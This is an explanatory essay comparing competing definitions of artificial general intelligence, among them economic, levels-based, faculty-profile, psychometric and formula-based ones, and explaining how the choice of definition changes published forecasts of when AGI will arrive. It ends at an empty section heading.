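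*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), counts it as a strength that economic definitions ignore a system's inner workings. But it points out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear economic value. A system's earnings would also understate its abilities if it could do a job that law or custom reserves for people.

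OpenAI's charter doesn't make clear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. If physical work does count, a machine without a body might never qualify, since much paid work, such as building houses and caring for the sick, is physical.

The standard also moves as AI improves. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, so work that AI can't do makes up a larger share. A system could therefore get better at everything it does without getting closer to doing most economically valuable work. Using the charter as a measure would require a list of jobs and their values as of a set date.

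The original terms of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, which has invested billions in the company, gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had reached AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a press report that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

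Accountants can check a profit figure, which makes it suitable for a contract, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars, and a brilliant machine would earn nothing if its owners gave it away. A panel avoids this problem, but its members still need a definition of AGI to apply.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a smaller economic test, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, though it could pass by making a lucky bet. Morris and colleagues like that the test takes many steps in the real world, but they worry about giving a machine no goal except profit.

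### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs at that level. They illustrate the grid with examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
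| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

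From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of adults who are fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on a few. The tasks are mental rather than physical and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues argue that a system must be able to learn to be general, because nobody can prepare it for every use in advance. This requirement is close to the learning condition of the science-based definition.

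The grid makes some disagreements easier to see. People who said in 2023 that language models were already AGI meant roughly what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso AGI, three levels higher. Many other definitions fit the Competent level.

But the grid does not come with a list of tasks to test systems on. Morris and colleagues also decline to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 percent. This makes it much easier to show that a system has not reached a level, by finding things that people can typically do and it can't, than to show that it has.

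In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan for testing, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and managing one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

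Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. An independent body would check the tasks and the results. The testers would then report what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. This gives a profile instead of a single score, and Burnell and colleagues don't name any one profile as the threshold for AGI.

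The choice of people matters a great deal. A system that reasons about contracts better than the median adult may still be much worse than the median lawyer, so this baseline is easier to beat than the skilled adults in the 2023 grid. On the other hand, beating the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, a person would have an even chance of being above the median on each, and the chance of being above it on all ten would be

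0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but most adults probably fall below the median somewhere. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with even one score below the median as having significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, so do most people.

The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests have large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, because judging the quality of something really new is very subjective. They do count forming concepts as part of learning, so a good test of learning might capture part of what Benson-Tilsen means by originary thinking.

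### A battery of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, set a threshold and have tested real systems. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measure this with a score on which 100 percent means AGI.

The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving many people different tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these abilities into ten domains, each counting for 10 percent of the score, and graded OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

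| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing clear prose | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit and stored knowledge can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
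| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what one has recently learned | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

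The scores in each domain are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its worst parts, but adding up the domains lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Using the lowest domain score instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, which would hide two years of rapid progress. They acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable, and that a system scoring 90 percent overall could still have a crippling form of amnesia.

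Tests designed for people may also not measure the same thing in a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine can't necessarily do what people with the same exam score can. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by testing many small abilities and recommending that graders reword the questions. Still, the theory describes which abilities go together in humans, and a machine's abilities might go together differently.

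*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't settle whether a system may wait for instructions. A well-educated adult decides to do things without a prompt, but the tests measure how well a system does what a tester asks. A machine could in theory score 100 percent without ever starting anything itself. OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy, so it would exclude that machine.

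### Intelligence as a formula

All these definitions use humans as the standard. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI and is an author of both DeepMind papers, had earlier tried to do without one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could apply equally to a person, a fly or a chess program. They started with an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and put it into mathematics:

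Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*

*π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.

*μ* is an environment, such as a game or a practical problem, that sends the agent observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards whether the coins are biased.

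*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can't exceed 1, so that no single environment can dominate the others.

*K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no short description.

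2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

*E* is the set of all environments with limited rewards that a computer could in principle simulate, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that got the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one would score about 0.001. A modest learner that got half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.0625, or 64 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a crude program that just records which actions have led to reward.

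The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do better on average if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the principle. The objection has some merit, because the problems people care about may not have short descriptions. A chemistry laboratory would take a very long program to describe, so being able to work in one would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

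In practice, nobody can calculate the score exactly, as with Chollet's measure. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but the formula is still used mainly in theory. It also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They suggest that some learning programs might not score far below a human.

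### General but weaker than a person

The formula separates how general a mind is from how closely it matches a human, which the other definitions tend to treat as the same thing. One machine might be able to learn any subject, from Finnish grammar to genetics, but never get beyond the level of a struggling 12-year-old. Another might have all the skills of a good office worker built in but be unable to learn anything else. The first machine would be more general, even though the second would score higher on almost any test of existing skills.

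The struggling learner is a weaker general mind of the kind Arbital's definition allows. It would meet the science-based definition's learning condition but not its science condition. Morris and colleagues could call it Emerging AGI. It would fail the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, although its total score might mislead, because a machine that is mediocre in all ten domains could get the same 40 percent as one that is excellent in four and hopeless in six.

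Generality also comes in degrees. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the 2023 grid for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels describe existing products better, but counting mastered tasks would still favour the office machine, because its makers could have built more tasks into it.

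### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, sets out Chen and colleagues' reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. They also see no good reason to demand more of machines than of other people, whom we judge by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

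Chen and colleagues group the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a summary from the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier, because hardly any humans reach it.

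They also answer several common objections. They argue that needing far more data than children do doesn't make language models less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. They reply that a model that acts only when asked could still be intelligent, as could an oracle that only answered questions. And they think it would be unfair to require a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio.

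The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that behaviour can't be enough to show that something is intelligent. In principle, a gigantic table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up its answers there would not be intelligent. We can infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we know that they produce their behaviour in much the same way as we do. We know that a computer's behaviour has a different origin, and Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to take this into account.

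His example shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It has less bearing on the models themselves, because no table could hold every possible conversation, and systems now do well in games whose answers they can't have stored. Maudlin would reply that his point is about what "intelligence" means. But the distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to know what a machine can do.

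Daniel Story, another commenter, found that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then call it biased towards humans to expect skills that involve controlling a body. The radio alien may well be intelligent, but by their definition it might not have general intelligence. They could fix this inconsistency by limiting the definition to tasks people can do through text, as many other definitions do in effect. That would weaken their conclusion, because the machine would then match only part of what humans can do.

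Will Conner argued that a generally intelligent system must be able to form and pursue new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle comparison merely assumes otherwise. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* similarly argues that the commentary as a whole takes for granted disputed answers about what intelligence is.

The chess example is the weakest of the replies. It holds for someone who will only play chess, but the speed of learning matters if the rules may change, and it matters even more in a new field of science. Chen and colleagues describe having skills, while Chollet's measure and the science-based definition both concern how a system gets them.

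This is also the main reason their conclusion doesn't apply to the science-based definition. They treat scientific breakthroughs as optional. Bensinger requires original contributions to a science of the physical world, which need not be revolutionary but must go beyond solving difficult problems set by others. One could accept everything in the *Nature* commentary and still think that no AGI exists by his definition.

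### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra seven months later, and executives took up the debate that philosophers had been having. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, while the ARC Prize Foundation declined to say so. Neither executive gave a definition, so anyone checking their claim has to supply one.

OpenAI's charter is the obvious standard for a claim about OpenAI's own product. But people still had to step in during more than half of the longer research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. That is hard to reconcile with the high autonomy the charter requires, though Astra could still be better than people at most shorter tasks.

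The evidence is incomplete for the other human-based definitions. Astra is far better than most skilled adults at mathematics and hacking, but the Competent level requires median skill at most tasks. The website for *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, but whether it would reach 100 percent depends largely on its memory.

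The definitions disagree about what to test. Astra did much better at the ARC games with software that preserved its reasoning and condensed long sessions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, although they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a very long working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. They say this hides a weakness and fails once a task takes days or weeks. Testers following different definitions could therefore judge Astra's memory differently after watching the same run.

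### The same cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to five cases. The average adult is a machine with the mental abilities of an average adult. The remote worker is an imaginary AI that does most paid remote work as well as people do but never forms a new theory. The design tool is a program that can only design civilisation-ending viruses. "Unclear" means the definition's wording is too vague to decide the case, and "open" means there isn't enough evidence to decide it.

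| Definition | AlphaFold | Average adult | Remote worker | Design tool | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | Unclear | No | Open, but autonomy is doubtful |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | No | Unclear | Probably | No | Open |
| Burnell and colleagues, above the median on all ten faculties | No | Probably not | Open | No | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 percent | No | Almost certainly not | Open | No | Open |
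| Legg and Hutter, no threshold | Very low score | Open | Open | Very low score | Open |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The science-based definition | No | Not alone | No | No | Open |

The average adult does surprisingly badly by these definitions. The charter excludes nearly everyone, because few people outperform others at most kinds of work. Whether an ordinary person qualifies under the 2023 grid depends on the tasks, which it doesn't list. Such a person is at least competent at everyday tasks but knows nothing of most professions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that full marks represent someone who has mastered every domain they test, not just someone with a degree. Their sample questions include calculus and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. A definition that most humans fail may still be useful for machines, but it doesn't describe the general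 intelligence that people share.

Measured against the science-based definition, the average adult can learn new fields and, if Bensinger is right, has the basic machinery for science, but one person lacks the power to threaten humanity.

The definitions differ most on the remote worker. It might transform the economy, and Chen and colleagues would have no reason to deny it general intelligence. Under the charter, the answer depends on whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical jobs. It would probably rate Competent or above on the grid, provided that it can learn new skills, as many remote jobs require. Whether it would pass the two sets of human tests is unclear, because doing a job well doesn't show which mental abilities a system is using. It fails the science-based definition because it never does original science, so by that definition AGI would not have arrived even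 if the remote worker had replaced most office jobs.

AlphaFold and the design tool get the same result in every row, although one helps to develop medicines and the other could end civilisation. All the definitions require breadth, so none of them can distinguish a harmless specialised system from a deadly one. Hendrycks and colleagues address this by giving some dangerous systems their own names. "Pandemic AI", for example, can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and may arrive before or after AGI.

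Most entries in Astra's column are undecided for lack of evidence. The exception is the entry for Chen and colleagues, who think earlier models had already met their standard. Under the science-based definition, Astra has shown that it can learn unfamiliar games and prove new theorems. It has not yet shown that it can do original work in a physical science or gain enough power to endanger humanity.

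### Choosing a definition for a purpose

A contract needs an event that both sides can verify, even if it has little to do with intelligence. An audited profit figure works better for this than any of the tests. If the parties care about ability, a panel of experts is the next best option.

The profiles proposed by Burnell and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues are the most useful for measuring progress, because they show what has improved and what hasn't. The 2023 grid serves more as a common vocabulary. Legg and Hutter's formula is useful for comparing simple learning programs and for working out what an ideal one would do.

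Labour policy needs a definition like the charter's, with a fixed list of jobs and a separate answer for physical work. The definition also has to include cost, which the charter doesn't mention. A machine that does a job better than a person but costs ten times the wage won't replace many workers. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation. They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

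The science-based definition is the only one in the table that includes danger to humanity. Morris and colleagues do expect the most extreme risks to emerge mainly at their Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence levels. But that prediction is about general systems that perform very well, and the design tool shows why governments would also need to watch for particular dangerous abilities.

### Whether to drop the term

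Some critics object to the concept itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls AGI little more than a good marketing slogan, told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds change so fast that they are bad at long-term planning.

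Chen and colleagues mention the view that even humans lack general intelligence, but set it aside. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran considers this the most important step in their argument, and doubts that Alan Turing, whom they cite in support, would have taken it.

Gopnik's argument is strong against a single quantity that makes a mind better at everything. It is weaker against the science-based definition, which depends on the fact that humans have mastered thousands of fields their ancestors never met. Several separate abilities, together with a culture that preserves what people learn, could explain this. If abilities conflict, as she argues, a machine built to learn very fast might be poor at something else that science requires. A company could then use different systems for different parts of the work.

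A more practical complaint is that the term causes confusion. Mitchell says it became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their field focused too much on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as an insult to everyone else's work. Definitions have since moved away from physical tasks, as robots continued to struggle with chores like folding laundry. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, says no regulation could fit every definition in use.

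*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should stop using the term to set their goals, and includes a table of definitions that differ widely. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* commentary, criticizes the commentary for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and concludes that the question is a bigger problem than the answer.

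In many settings, people could drop the term AGI without losing anything. A law about dangerous biology can name the dangerous abilities, and a forecast about jobs can name the jobs. Karnofsky and Wildeford both chose other terms for what worried them. But a list of abilities or jobs includes only what somebody has thought of. A system that can learn any field may acquire an ability that isn't on the list, and people who want to discuss that possibility need some word for it, even if they have to define the word each time.

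## How the definition changes forecasts

Serious forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from about 2027 to about 2075, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different events.

### What each date refers to

Benson-Tilsen gives the latest date for AGI. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, from July 2023, he gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 percent over the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. By AGI he means a machine that affects the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way. He was embarrassed to give numbers because they depend on things he had no idea about, such as how many people will be doing original research on intelligence in 15 years. In 2026 he wrote that nobody knows whether AGI will come soon or late.

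Demski's forecast was for a different kind of system, one that keeps making itself more capable, quickly and with no obvious limit. At the start of *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen reports that, as he understands it, Demski gives about a 50 percent chance of this "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence" by 2029. During the exchange, Demski lowered his estimate to about 30 percent by 2030.

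The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones separately. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. The group reserves "AGI" for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

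In August 2026 AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier. It also described a simple way to calculate one. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. The time remaining is then

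5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's value of *u*, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and with that figure the wait grows to about 44 months, or spring 2030. The group's full model is more complicated, and it also uses company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, though the same people chose the inputs for each.

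Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a government slowed AI down and no automated coder appeared until 2040, that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, has two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the system as a machine. The system also has to answer expert questions in many subjects, write programs, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

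In Metaculus' list from June 2026, the central estimate for the easier question was June 2028. Readings from July range from September 2027 to August 2028 for the easier question and from November 2030 to October 2032 for the harder one, so the exact date on the site deserves little weight. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that uses the harder question's criteria, has shown an expected year of 2036. That year is an average, so even a small chance of a very late date makes it later.

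Surveys of experts give later dates, but for more demanding events. In a June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes an AGI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their median date without that assumption would be later.

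AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, gives 2042 as the year for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. The forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the corresponding year was 2047, but it was 2116 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the researchers evidently pictured different things when they answered the two questions.

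The table leaves out most of the conditions.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes four fixed tests | September 2027 to August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Demski | Fast, unbounded self-improvement | About 30 percent by 2030 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 to October 2032 |
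| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats most professionals at all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Benson-Tilsen | Effects on humanity's scale, by humanity's route | About 2075 |

### One forecaster with three dates

Even a single person can have several dates for AGI without contradicting themselves. Take three milestones, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

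A. A system can learn unfamiliar fields about as well as people can.

B. It can also do original science.

C. It can also gain enough power through science to endanger humanity.

C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A. So for any date *t*

P(C by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*) ≤ P(A by *t*)

Here is what one forecaster might believe, with invented probabilities.

| By the end of | A | B | C |
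|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2035 | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| 2040 | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| 2050 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

This forecaster's median date for AGI is 2030, 2040 or 2050, depending on which milestone the term refers to. Newspapers that quoted these dates without the milestones could report a disagreement among experts, even though all three dates come from one forecaster.

C can't be more likely than B, but a vivid story makes this easy to forget. A detailed account of an AI that invents new weapons and seizes power may feel more believable than the statement that AI will do original science by 2035, even though the account can come true only if AI does original science. The two can be equally likely if reaching B would immediately lead to C. Bensinger's view comes close to this, since he expects scientific ability and dangerous power to arrive within a few years of each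 other.

Real forecasters also give different dates for different milestones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after checking their numbers found they were close to Lifland on both of the group's milestones. They expected the automated coder a little earlier than he did and the expert-level AI a little later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a slightly under 30 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, double the earlier estimate. That milestone requires more than an automated coder, because research includes deciding what to try.

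### Science and the economy

Some definitions of AGI could be met in either order. Suppose one person uses "AGI" for a system that does original science and another uses it for one that does most paid work, including physical work. AI could transform chemistry while the work of plumbers and nurses stayed the same. It could also take over most ordinary work without producing a new scientific idea, like the remote worker in the earlier comparison of definitions.

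So either scientific or economic AGI could come first. If someone gives scientific AGI a 40 percent chance by 2040 and economic AGI a 35 percent chance, the chance of having both by then could be anything from 0 to 35 percent, and the chance of having at least one could be anything from 40 to 75 percent. To narrow these ranges, we also need to know how much the person expects progress in one area to bring progress in the other.

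In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, said they expect AI's main economic effect to come from doing ordinary work everywhere, because only a small share of the economy's spending goes to research. Barnett suggests assembling flat-pack furniture as a good test for a robot, though it seems unimpressive because almost everyone can do it.

Erdil thinks some tasks may be hard to automate precisely because people barely differ at them. If people are all about equally good at something, evolution has probably already made them very good at it, so a machine must improve a lot to match them. People differ hugely at chess, which evolution never selected for. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from ordinary club player to world champion level. He accepts that there are counterexamples, but the idea helps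 explain how a machine could prove theorems before it could reliably fit a shelf.

An economic definition of AGI makes Barnett's forecast later. He expected AI with the necessary abilities in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, but his median for 30 percent annual economic growth was 20 years or slightly more. He was only 70 to 80 percent sure that such abilities would produce that much growth. If he was 75 percent sure, he would need to be 67 percent confident that the abilities exist before he gave the growth an even chance, even if it followed without delay, because 0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5.

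Physical work could also delay AGI under the science-based definition, at least in Bensinger's version, which includes running experiments. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. This work is probably more like running a laboratory than a mathematics benchmark is.

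### Disagreement that remains when the words are fixed

A simple way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to ask everyone to forecast the same event and compare their dates. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

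Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were forecasting the same event, so their forecasts differed because they had different views of how AI would develop. Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on models that estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have that much. Erdil thought there was a 50 percent chance that this kind of model captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of it, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. His median was longer mostly because, in the other 50 percent of cases, he saw no clear path to AGI and defaulted to several decades. By March 2025 he had lowered his median from 40 years to about 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected.

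Besides differing over terminology, Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed about what it would take to fix the models of 2025, although they saw much the same weaknesses in them.

Benson-Tilsen thinks a powerful mind needs many ideas about how to think, which evolution found through an immense search and people have mostly not rediscovered. Computing power has grown enormously, but the supply of original thinkers who produce such ideas has grown much less. He suspects that people who expect AGI soon assume, without saying so, that because AI succeeds at more and more tasks, it will soon succeed at new kinds of thinking too. He wants a positive reason to believe this, because the lack of a known obstacle isn't enough to justify it.

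Demski answers that AI companies have already changed their approach twice when a method was yielding smaller gains. They added training on human ratings, which led to ChatGPT in 2022, and then training on problems with checkable answers, which led to the reasoning models of 2024. He expects more such changes.

A listener named Mateusz compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole, arguing that however many known weaknesses researchers fix, others that nobody has thought of will appear. Demski replied that researchers can try again when they fail to fix a weakness, and that they don't have to fix them all. They only need AI that is good enough at AI research to take over the work.

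The two forecasts differ mostly on this last point. If AI can find the missing ideas, their number matters less, and Demski's dates become plausible. The 2026 evidence on AI's part in AI research supports him on engineering but bears much less on ideas. Demski admits that his view is unsettled. After talking to Benson-Tilsen, his median for superintelligence is decades away, and after talking to Kokotajlo it is less than ten years away. Since his estimate moves that much, he probably has not found an argument that settles the question.

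### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy by scoring their predictions. One common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and another gives 4 percent. If people are still alive in 2031, the first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets 0.0016, where lower is better. If AI does kill everyone, the second person's forecast was far worse, but nobody would be left to score it. The lower forecast gets the better score whenever anyone is alive to calculate it, so the scores can't show which person judged the risk better. Years without a catastrophe will make the worried forecasters look foolish even if the danger was real. Prediction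 markets have the same problem, because a winning bet on extinction never pays out.

A definition that requires an AI to be dangerous, but not to have caused a disaster, is not much easier to apply. Two observers could look at the same confined machine and disagree for years about whether it could take over if released.

The usual remedy is to forecast something observable that should happen at about the same time. People on both sides should be able to recognise a good resolution criterion, the event that settles whether a forecast came true. But each substitute in use can happen without the ability it stands for.

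- A system could pass Metaculus' tests through training on similar ones. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to develop really new capabilities, would satisfy even the harder question. Its traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 percent, though only a handful of people had bet.
- A company could prefer AI to its human programmers because the AI is good at programming, even if it had never had an idea about anything else.
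- Economic growth could pass 5 percent because of a boom in building data centres.

The substitutes can also fail to happen when the ability exists. An employer might keep a human in a job that AI could do because the law requires a person to take responsibility. A system that could meet all the conditions of a Metaculus question might go untested because nobody organises the tests.

A forecasting question also needs a way to settle doubtful cases. According to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the easier question can be resolved by a demonstration or by a credible, confident statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on what most of its panel will agree to call AGI, so forecasters are partly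 predicting how experts will use the term.

Using several substitutes helps, as long as they fail for different reasons. It would be strange if AI passed the tests, replaced the programmers, ran a laboratory and doubled the rate of economic growth, but had no general ability to learn. If it did only the first two, it would still be unclear whether it had that ability.

### Synthetic bacteria and moving goalposts

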